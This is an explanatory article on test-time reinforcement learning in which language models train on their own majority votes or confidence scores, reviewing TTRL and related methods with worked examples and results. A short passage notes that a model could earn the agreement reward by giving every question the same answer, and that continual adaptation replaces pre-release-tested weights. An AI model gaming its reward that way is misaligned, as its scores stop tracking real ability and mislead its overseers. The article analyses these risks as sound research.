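# Test-time reinforcement learning with self-generated rewards

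## What does it mean for a model to train itself while in use?

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on the questions it is being asked, without anyone supplying the right answers. When the rewards are self-generated, the model also produces the scores that determine which of its outputs training makes more likely. Ordinarily, developers finish training a model before they release it, and using it does not change it.

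A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes this question with three answers from a language model, two of $108 and one of $96, which leaves out the appetizer. Suppose a model is given the question in use, without the correct answer, and samples eight answers, six of $108 and two of $96. A program finds the most common answer, scores each output 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the model so that $108 becomes more likely next time. This is, in outline, the method introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning.

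The answer 108 happens to be right, but the procedure never checked it. If six of the eight outputs had omitted the appetizer, the same program would have trained the model towards 96 just as strongly.

### Weights, rollouts and rewards

Training a language model means changing its weights, a very large set of numbers. The model combines these weights with a text in a fixed calculation that gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries.

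In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, written π(y | x) for output y and prompt x. The model's weights, written θ, determine these probabilities. A rollout is one complete output, including the reasoning and the final answer, and a reward is a number assigned to it. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with the known correct one, and this is called a ground-truth reward. A self-generated reward uses only the model's own outputs, probabilities or judgements. In the restaurant example, the program treated the majority answer as if it were correct. An answer used this way is called a pseudo-label.

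The aim of training is to raise the average reward. A yes-or-no reward has no slope to climb, but the probability of a rollout does, and policy-gradient methods exploit this. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the standard formula for the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J(θ) = average over rollouts of [ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

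Here J is the average reward. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make rollout y more likely. The advantage A sets how far to go in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. Each update samples rollouts, scores them, averages their directions weighted by advantage, and takes a small step along the result. The next update samples new rollouts from the changed model.

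Yang and colleagues separate the source of the reward from the optimiser, which uses rewards to update the model. A training system built for labelled questions therefore needs only a different reward function to run on unlabelled ones.

A raw reward makes a poor advantage, since a score of 1 means little on a question where every rollout scores 1. The advantage therefore measures a reward against a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses the group's own average:

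A = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

This is the group-relative advantage. In the restaurant case, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six agreeing rollouts gets +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. If all eight had agreed, every reward would equal the average and the question would contribute nothing to the update. Each agreeing rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer agree. If only two had agreed and the other six had each given a different answer, each of the two would get +1.73.

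The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this advantage only compares an output with others from the same prompt, which is why practitioners often run GRPO with many samples per question; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. If all the answers in a group of eight are wrong, a ground-truth reward scores them all 0 and the weights don't change, but a majority vote still gives the most common answer a 1.

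GRPO also limits updates in two ways, neither of which depends on whether the reward is correct. It caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

### Extra computation, notes, and changed weights

A model can do better on a question without changing its weights, for example by reasoning for longer or by sampling forty answers and reporting the most common one. It retains nothing from this extra computation after it answers.

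A system can also keep notes on strategies, earlier mistakes or facts about a user, and add the relevant ones to later prompts. This makes a lasting change to the system's behaviour without changing the model, and a person can read the notes and delete a bad one.

Test-time training updates a model's weights using the inputs the model is being asked to handle, without their correct answers. These updates are not human-readable. Because every prompt runs through the same weights, an update made on one question can also change the answers to others.

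Papers draw these distinctions differently. Zuo and colleagues use "test-time scaling" for both repeated sampling and weight updates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaling" only for extra computation with fixed parameters, and "test-time learning" for both weight updates and writing to an external memory. A reader who meets either term can check what, if anything, stays changed after the model answers.

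The three can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) combines each of five ways of handling context with each of three treatments of the weights, which are either frozen or trained by one of two methods. Fourteen of the fifteen combinations adapt, and the other is a baseline with frozen weights and no earlier experience in the prompt. The experiment scores only the first round of each task, before the system has adapted to that task, so the score reflects what carried over from earlier tasks. Majority-vote training also combines approaches, because it uses extra computation for sampling to obtain a signal for changing the weights.

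### How long an update lasts

Three regimes differ in what happens to the weights after an update, and an error has a different reach in each.

In per-question adaptation, the system adapts to one question, answers it and restores the original weights, so a bad update spoils only one answer. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) cites TTT-Discover, a system that searches for solutions to open scientific problems, as an example of adaptation to a single problem. Its reward comes from running and measuring candidate solutions, which is more reliable than a vote. A system can also adapt to a longer task. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) updates a small set of add-on weights as it works and resets them before the next task.

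In fixed-set adaptation, the model trains repeatedly on a collected batch of questions and then answers those same questions. Zuo and colleagues did this for 80 training episodes on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and for 10 on the larger MATH-500. Most published evidence on self-generated rewards comes from this regime, and mostly from small open models on mathematics. Because the batch repeats, by the fifth pass the model voting on a question has already trained four times on its own earlier votes on that question.

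In continual adaptation, the model updates on an endless stream of questions and never resets, so each update builds on all the previous ones. A deployed assistant that learned from its users would work this way, but this is the regime with the least evidence for language models. Zuo and colleagues left streaming data to future work. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) observes that existing test-time reinforcement learning assumes a single domain, and *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) adds that most such methods take no explicit steps to preserve the model's earlier abilities. In image classification, where researchers have studied long streams for years, Niu and colleagues report that new updates still overwrite old abilities and wrong pseudo-labels still accumulate. A gain on a fixed set of 30 problems is therefore weak evidence of how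 a method would perform on a continuing stream.

### Where the idea came from

The practice began with images. A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on blurred or noisy ones. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) let the classifier adjust to each picture before classifying it. During training, the network also learned a side task, which was to predict how many quarter turns a program had rotated an image. At test time, the program rotated the incoming picture, the network took ten training steps on the side task, and the updated network classified the picture. The standard version then discarded the update. An online version kept it from one picture to the next, which more than tripled accuracy on many kinds of image damage. It was tested under easy conditions, with one kind of damage at a time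 and the pictures in shuffled order. Unlike in later methods, the labels for the side task were always correct, because the program had rotated the images itself.

A year later, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the side task and trained the classifier on its own confidence. The method lowers the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, which is small when nearly all the probability is on one class. It adjusts less than 1% of the parameters. On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of damaged photographs, its error was 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for the best earlier robust training. The researchers noted that, on a single prediction, the objective has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. They optimised whole batches over shared parameters to prevent this, but adaptation still raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when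 a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers.

Voting came from work on language models, and at first it involved no training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They attributed this to correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. They also found that the model gave its solutions nearly equal probabilities whether they were right or wrong, so the vote carried information that the probability of any single solution did not.

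Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each question in a training set, kept those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the 540-billion-parameter model on them. On separate GSM8K test questions, accuracy with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The researchers acknowledged that the majority answer can be wrong, but they relied on the fact that wrong majorities in their data were usually smaller and so contributed fewer training examples.

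Other researchers then added rewards and comparisons between answers. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023) used a model's evaluation of its own output as the reward for reinforcement learning. In its history of voting-based methods, *Semantic Voting* (2025) next lists a 2024 method that trained a model to prefer its most-voted answer over its least-voted one.

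Reinforcement learning on a self-generated reward predated TTRL, which appeared in April 2025. Huang and colleagues had trained on one set of questions and tested on another, whereas Zuo and colleagues trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves. They also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, which lowered the probability of rollouts outside the majority as well as raising the probability of those within it. The pseudo-labels came from a new majority vote among the current model's samples at each step, so they could change as the model did. One 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Within weeks, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed almost the same reward and predicted that it would help as long as the majority answer stayed more accurate than a single sample.

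### Three questions at stake

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which one policy produces both the candidate answers and the signal that selects among them, so each update changes the next candidates. If the majority is wrong, the right answer becomes rarer and harder to sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote into two parts. One comes from sampling too few answers, and more rollouts reduce it. The other arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and it is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

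Because the reward measures agreement, a model could earn it in full by answering every question with the same number. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Experiments are needed to determine how readily training leads to such shortcuts, and under what conditions.

When a model trains itself while in use, training may no longer be a separate phase. Developers test a model before release on the assumption that people will use the same weights. If the model adapts to each question and then resets, those tests still apply to its starting weights. If it adapts continually, the first update replaces the tested weights, and every answer the model gives may also become training data that affects the next one.

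## How does majority-vote reinforcement work?

In TTRL, a vote among the model's own outputs takes the place of the answer key. Zuo and colleagues left the rest of the training system alone, and their reward function fits in a few lines of Python. For each question, the program goes through these steps:

1. It samples 64 outputs from the current model.
2. It extracts the final answer from each output and ignores the reasoning.
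3. It takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
4. It keeps 32 of the outputs for training, and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. It converts the rewards into group-relative advantages and updates the weights.

The program later returns to the same question with the updated model and holds a new vote. If y* is the pseudo-label, the reward for an answer ŷ is:

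R(ŷ, y*) = 1 if ŷ = y*, and 0 otherwise

The objective is still the highest average reward:

max over θ of E[ R(ŷ, y*) ]

The majority answer y* can change with each new vote, whereas an answer key would stay fixed throughout training. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, an output that reaches the majority answer through faulty reasoning earns the same reward of 1 as one with sound reasoning.

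A large vote matters because the majority in a small sample can differ from the answer the model gives most often. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the right answer wins a 9-sample vote about 73% of the time and a 65-sample vote about 95% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, these percentages apply to the wrong answer, so a larger vote makes an error more likely.

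Votes are closer on some benchmark problems than on others. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of 83 problems from the AMC, a series of American school mathematics competitions. On some problems nearly all the answers agreed, and on others they were spread over many different values.

### An example with eight rollouts

Suppose eight rollouts answer A four times, B three times and C once. The rule selects the most frequent answer, so A wins without an absolute majority. The four A rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each A rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each B or C rollout has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, even though B was only one vote behind A. The update makes the A outputs more likely and the others less likely.

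If A is true, the answer key would have produced exactly the same rewards. If B is true, it would have produced very different ones:

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the answer key, if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1 | −0.77 |
| B | 3 | −1 | +1.29 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −0.77 |

The vote gives seven of the eight rollouts, all but C, an advantage with the wrong sign. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training as amplifying the error in this case, since it rewards the wrong rollouts and suppresses the correct minority. The next eight rollouts will probably include fewer Bs, which widens A's lead, but updates on other questions change the same weights and may favour B.

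When all eight rollouts answer A, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no influence on the update, whether A is right or wrong. The standard deviation is also zero, so *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator so that each advantage is 0 instead of an undefined 0/0.

When a group is nearly unanimous, with seven As and one B, each A has an advantage of +0.38, while the B has −2.65. Dissenting answers thus receive a larger penalty as they become rarer, until they stop appearing in the sample and the question stops contributing to training.

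### What the experiments found

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL separately on four benchmarks. Three are mathematical: AIME 2024, the AMC problems, and MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The fourth, GPQA-Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions. After training on a benchmark, each model answered the same questions again, 16 times each. Its pass@1 score is the percentage of those answers that were correct. The scores below are from before and after training.

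| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
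| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba built for mathematics, which went from about four correct answers to about twelve on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues repeated the gain in three more runs, posted with their code, that scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% (13, 13 and 14 questions). Those runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 40.2% in the table.

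The same model's GPQA score fell from 29.1 to 27.7, a loss of about three of the 198 science questions. The other models improved on GPQA by at most 5 points, and each gained more on every mathematics benchmark. Mistral-Nemo gained nothing on AIME. Its starting score of 0.8 is about four correct answers in 480 attempts, so there was almost never a correct answer for a vote to select. It gained about 10 points on the two easier mathematics benchmarks.

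Some of the improvement came from something other than mathematical ability. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Its score rose by 45 points at level 1, the easiest, from 25.9 to 71.2, and by 17 points at the hardest level, from 22.3 to 39.2. They concluded that the model knew too little to learn much from the hardest problems. But difficulty cannot explain why the untrained model scored lower at level 1 than at level 3, where it scored 36.3.

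Output lengths suggest another cause. At level 1, the average output shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and the program cut off any output at 3,072. The untrained model was probably being marked wrong on problems it could solve because it ran on too long or didn't state its answer in a form the program could extract. Training towards the vote would correct these habits quickly.

This 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME scores also depend on how they are measured. When Zuo and colleagues averaged over sampled answers, the score rose from 7.7 before training to 15.8 after. With greedy decoding, it was 20.0 both before and after, although the earlier figure came from another paper's evaluation. The model answered more consistently after training, but it solved no more problems with greedy decoding.

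Later reruns found smaller gains for instruction-tuned models. Bai and colleagues report that TTRL raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2 to 13.3 on AIME 2024, a gain of about one question, and from 70.4 to 77.6 on MATH-500. The base Qwen2.5-7B in the table gained 15 points on AIME 2024 and 20 on MATH-500, and finished with higher scores than the instruction-tuned model on both.

### Beating the model's own vote

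Zuo and colleagues had reason to think that the starting model's majority-vote accuracy would be a ceiling. A model trained on its own majority answers should, at best, learn to give those answers on a single try. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.7% on MATH-500 with single answers and 66.4% by majority vote among 64 answers, a figure that *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) takes from the original experiments. Training should therefore have raised single-answer accuracy by at most about 20 points.

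Training raised the model's single-answer accuracy by nearly 37 points, to 83.4% on a set of 500 questions. Majority-vote accuracy rose to 85.2%, which means that the most common answer became correct on a net 94 questions. Training on one question in isolation would be unlikely to do this, because each update favours the answer that is already ahead. But the procedure takes new votes on every question as training proceeds, and what the model learns from other questions can change those votes. In a run on AMC with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zuo and colleagues saw single-answer accuracy and the accuracy of a 16-answer vote rise together.

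The ceiling was an unproven intuition. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers. Its majority-vote accuracy improved, as did its accuracy on questions outside its training set.

### Comparison with the true answers

A stricter comparison sets TTRL against reinforcement learning on the same test questions with the correct answers supplied. Zuo and colleagues treated this as the practical upper limit for their method, and found that TTRL came close to it. They also compared TTRL with models that other groups had trained on labelled problems. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.3 on AIME 2024 after TTRL, the same as Oat-Zero-7B, which had learned from 8,900 labelled problems. Zuo and colleagues conceded that this comparison seems unfair, since only the TTRL model had trained on the test questions.

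*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found a larger difference between majority votes and true answers with longer training. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, once with each kind of label, and tested it on separate competition problems. The model trained on votes at first did as well as the one trained on true answers, or better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward for agreement kept rising. When the same base model trained on only 40 AMC problems, its accuracy on them rose and stayed up, and its AIME 2024 score also improved.

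Wilson and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base, training one model on true answers and another on majority votes, with the same questions at every step. On problems outside the training set, the model trained on true answers finished with the more accurate majority vote, while the model trained on votes had mainly improved its single answers. Majority votes can therefore replace true answers quite well for a short run on a small set of questions, which is how Zuo and colleagues used them, but the evidence for longer runs is less favourable.

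### When training fails

Zuo and colleagues identified two conditions under which TTRL may fail. The first is that the model has too little knowledge of the task, as with Mistral-Nemo on AIME. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which treats TTRL as essentially self-rewarded reinforcement learning with a majority vote, tested this condition on logic tasks as well as mathematics. In its experiments, a Qwen model and a Llama model trained for 30 steps on each of several tasks. Scores rose substantially where the model was already suited to the task, such as Qwen on mathematics, and barely or not at all elsewhere.

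The second condition is a poor choice of training settings. In failed runs on AIME 2024, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout, meaning its answers never settled. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, was one setting that mattered. Zuo and colleagues used 0.6 for most models but 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and those that reason at length, because more varied outputs helped on hard problems. Small, difficult benchmarks also needed more training episodes, so AIME had 80 and AMC had 30.

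Without known answers, TTRL users can't choose these settings by measuring accuracy. Zuo and colleagues suggest monitoring entropy, average reward and the share of outputs that give the majority answer. These metrics show when a run fails to converge, but not when it converges on wrong answers, because entropy falls and agreement rises in that case too.

### New questions and open-ended answers

Each score in the table comes from questions the model had just trained on. The model never saw the correct answers, so the scores fairly measure how well it adapts to a known set of questions, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would do on new ones. Bai and colleagues worry that a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set will learn the wording of the questions rather than the logic behind them. However, when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time, its scores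 improved on all the others.

TTRL also needs answers that a program can compare. If the program treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, it would split the vote between them. The problem is worse for essays, advice or summaries, where no two outputs are likely to match. Eight different essays would get one vote each, and the pseudo-code would choose the first and penalise the other seven. *TTRSD* (2026), which adapts the approach to questions about images, has the same restriction. It suggests that open-ended tasks may require a program that groups answers by meaning, or a trained verifier. Either would add another possible source of error to the reward.

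### Larger models, images and agents

The largest model in these experiments is still Qwen2.5-32B, from the original paper. *TTPO* (2026) used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Wilson and colleagues also stopped at 8 billion. Zuo and colleagues argue that TTRL works better as models grow because larger models vote more accurately, but their results give this limited support. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B both started at 7.9 and finished at 23.3 and 24.0, respectively, though the larger model gained more on the other three benchmarks.

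*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Its main change was to reward each answer by its share of the votes. In the eight-rollout example, A would earn 0.5, B 0.375 and C 0.125. The advantages would be about +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, so the runner-up gets a much lighter penalty than under TTRL. The method also rewards low entropy in the group, but that term is the same for all eight rollouts, so it cancels out of the advantages. Training on 20 unlabelled images per dataset gave average gains of 24.6% in object recognition and 10.0% in answering questions, across 16 datasets.

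Those experiments used multiple-choice answers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, let the models answer freely and found that most of the improvement was in how the answers were worded. Training with TTRV turned 4,131 answers from wrong to right under exact matching, but in 72.3% of these cases the original answer already contained the correct one, as when "A car" became "Car". Exact-match accuracy rose by 3.36 points, while the share of outputs that contained the correct answer fell by 0.41 points.

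He and colleagues also tested TTRL itself on questions the models had not trained on. Each model adapted to 20 examples from a dataset and then answered the rest. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 54.4% to 57.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model, from 52.3% to 61.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 65.7% to 66.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Nearly half of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from a single counting test, where its score rose from 36.0% to 68.8%. A jump that large after 20 unlabelled examples more likely reflects a change in how the model wrote its answers than a new ability to count.

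There is even less evidence for agents. Zuo and colleagues left agent tasks to future work. The closest work is *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025), which presents a method for models that operate software by locating buttons and other elements on a screen. Two good predictions of a button's position will rarely have identical coordinates, so the method rewards agreement on a region of the screen. But locating a button is only one step in an agent's work, and the button has a single correct location. A whole task, such as booking a trip, can be completed in many ways, and two successful attempts may not share a short answer that a program could use for a majority vote.

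## What other rewards can a model give itself?

A majority vote works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Other self-generated rewards use the probabilities the model computes as it writes, the meaning of its answers instead of their exact form, or its own judgment of a finished answer. Yang and colleagues separate rewards derived from the model from those that depend on a reference answer or on feedback from an environment, such as the result of running a program. Only a reference answer or an environment can give the model new information about a question.

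Most of the methods below train much like TTRL and change only how the reward is calculated. Several were trained on one set of questions and tested on another, so they are not test-time methods as published. But their rewards don't require correct answers, so a system could compute them on the questions it receives in use.

### Confidence

Confidence rewards reduce the model's next-token probabilities to one number per rollout. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the rollout, N is the vocabulary size, and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t.

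Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is a measure called self-certainty. They named the general approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback, or RLIF. The reward is:

r = (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T·N)) Σ_t Σ_v log( N · p_t(v) )

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight in the sum, so the reward is highest when the model gives extremely low probabilities to most tokens.

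Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy instead, in a method called RENT:

r = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v)

RENT rewards the model for low entropy, which Tent minimised for image classifiers. Each token is weighted by its probability, and the reward is highest when one token has nearly all the probability at every step. Negative entropy equals KL(p_t ‖ U) minus a constant, where p_t is the model's next-token distribution and U is the uniform distribution. Intuitor uses the same divergence in the opposite direction, KL(U ‖ p_t).

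This difference can change which output wins. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and compare two possible distributions for the next one:

| | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 | 1.27 |

Negative entropy is higher for the first distribution, where the model gives most of the probability to one token. Self-certainty is higher for the second, where the model gives almost no probability to two tokens and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

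Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, rewarded the probability of the whole output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

r = p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T)

This reward is derived from majority voting, which favours the model's most common answer. The quantity to maximise is the probability that two independent samples are identical, Σ_y π(y | x)², which is also the average probability the model gives to its own samples. This requires stricter agreement than a vote, because two correct solutions with different wording count as different outputs. The reward also favours short outputs, since each extra token multiplies an output's probability by at most 1.

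These products are tiny. If each token in a 500-token solution has a probability of 0.97, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.0000002. Li and colleagues found that training improved when they added a constant such as 0.1 to each sample's weight. For long solutions, that constant would be far larger than the probability, so the update would treat all the samples almost equally.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang et al., 2025) tested EM-RL, whose reward is also negative entropy. One version uses the same formula as RENT. The other averages the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t), which removes the automatic penalty for length. A further variant, RLSF, uses only the tokens of the final answer and rewards the gap in probability between the two most likely choices for each token.

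Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without using rewards. Their method, EM-FT, fine-tunes a model to minimise entropy directly on text it has generated, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The exact gradient of a model's average entropy has two parts. EM-FT follows the part that sharpens the probabilities at each step of a given text, while EM-RL follows the part that shifts the model towards texts in which those probabilities are already sharp. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) observes that earlier work had left unclear how either approach relates to true entropy minimisation.

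### Results of training on confidence

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling seven solutions to each. On MATH-500, Intuitor raised the model's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training on either true answers or majority votes raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on true answers lowered it to 8.5%. They attribute this to Intuitor rewarding the whole output instead of only the final answer.

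A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. The model originally produced repetitive text, so the gain probably came more from learning to write coherent solutions than from learning arithmetic.

RENT is closer to TTRL, because Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves for every benchmark except GSM8K. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. To check the effect of formatting, they trained the same model with a reward for correct formatting, whether or not the answer was right. It reached 15.6%, so formatting could explain less than a third of the gain. They also found that confidence was most closely related to accuracy in the last few tokens of an output, and hardly at all in the early ones.

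In a comparison of RENT, TTRL and Intuitor on the same model, RENT had the best average over five benchmarks, with 57.7% against 55.9% for TTRL and 55.5% for Intuitor. Its lead over TTRL came from AIME, where it scored 27.0% to TTRL's 17.2%, a difference of about three questions. On the other four benchmarks, the averages for RENT and TTRL were almost identical.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions for at most 20 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, which it had not trained on, rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. They acknowledge that the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation. The brief training more likely corrected its output habits than taught it new mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues report that EM-RL, also tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with 60,000 labelled examples.

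A confidence reward doesn't require a short answer, so Prabhudesai and colleagues consider it more general than voting. But all five of their benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so their results don't show whether confidence predicts the quality of an essay.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether raising mean self-certainty leads to lasting improvement. Instead of using the mean, it ranks the tokens in each response by certainty, compares responses with one another at different ranks, and converts the results into a yes-or-no reward.

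### Agreement in meaning

The eight-essay problem, in which every output gets one vote, has a possible solution in EMPO, a method that counts meanings instead of strings. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, put two outputs in the same cluster if each one implies the other. For mathematics, they compared answers with text-matching rules, and for free-form questions they could use a small language model. The reward for an output is its cluster's share of the group:

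r = (number of outputs in the cluster) / (number of outputs in the group)

When answers are short, this is the same vote share that TTRV used for images. EMPO also calculates the entropy of these shares, called the semantic entropy, and trains only on questions where it falls between two thresholds. This entropy is 0 when all eight outputs agree, 0.97 when they split 4–3–1, and 2.08 when all eight differ. The upper threshold excludes questions on which the model is mostly guessing. The lower one excludes questions where its outputs nearly always agree, because more training on them could make it overconfident.

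EMPO raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The model had trained on 18,000 free-form questions, but MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so the gain is indirect evidence about open-ended answers. Clustering also adds a new way to fail, because if the small model merges two answers that differ in an important detail, the wrong one gets the same reward as the right one.

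### Agreement across questions and reasoning steps

Another approach checks whether an answer survives a change of wording. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, a paper first titled *Co-Reward*, paired each question with a rephrased version that has the same answer. The model answers both, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other:

r(y) = 1 if y matches the majority answer to the other version, and 0 otherwise

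If the majority answer is A for both the original question and the rephrased one, the effect is much like TTRL. If the original gets five As and three Bs while the rephrased one gets three As and five Bs, the update favours B on the original and A on the rephrased one, because each takes its label from the other's majority. These updates weaken the existing majorities, which TTRL would have strengthened, and they partly cancel out because both versions run through the same weights. A mistake that appears in both majorities still earns a full reward, and a bad rephrasing can produce a wrong label for a question the model had answered correctly.

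The paper compares several rewards on Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the same mathematics problems:

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 |
| Entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 |

On MATH-500, models trained with self-certainty, entropy and voting rewards score within 0.4 points of each other, a difference of two questions. The differences are larger on GSM8K. However, the untrained model scored far lower on GSM8K than on the harder MATH-500, which suggests that it often failed to present its answers properly. Some of the differences on GSM8K may therefore reflect how well each reward corrected that problem.

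*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, which also uses the reasoning that leads to an answer. After each step of a solution, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer that appeared in the group. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer is the most probable, as a fraction of the solution's length. For example, if a ten-step solution's own answer is the most probable at eight steps, and the last step at which another answer is the most probable is step three, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3.

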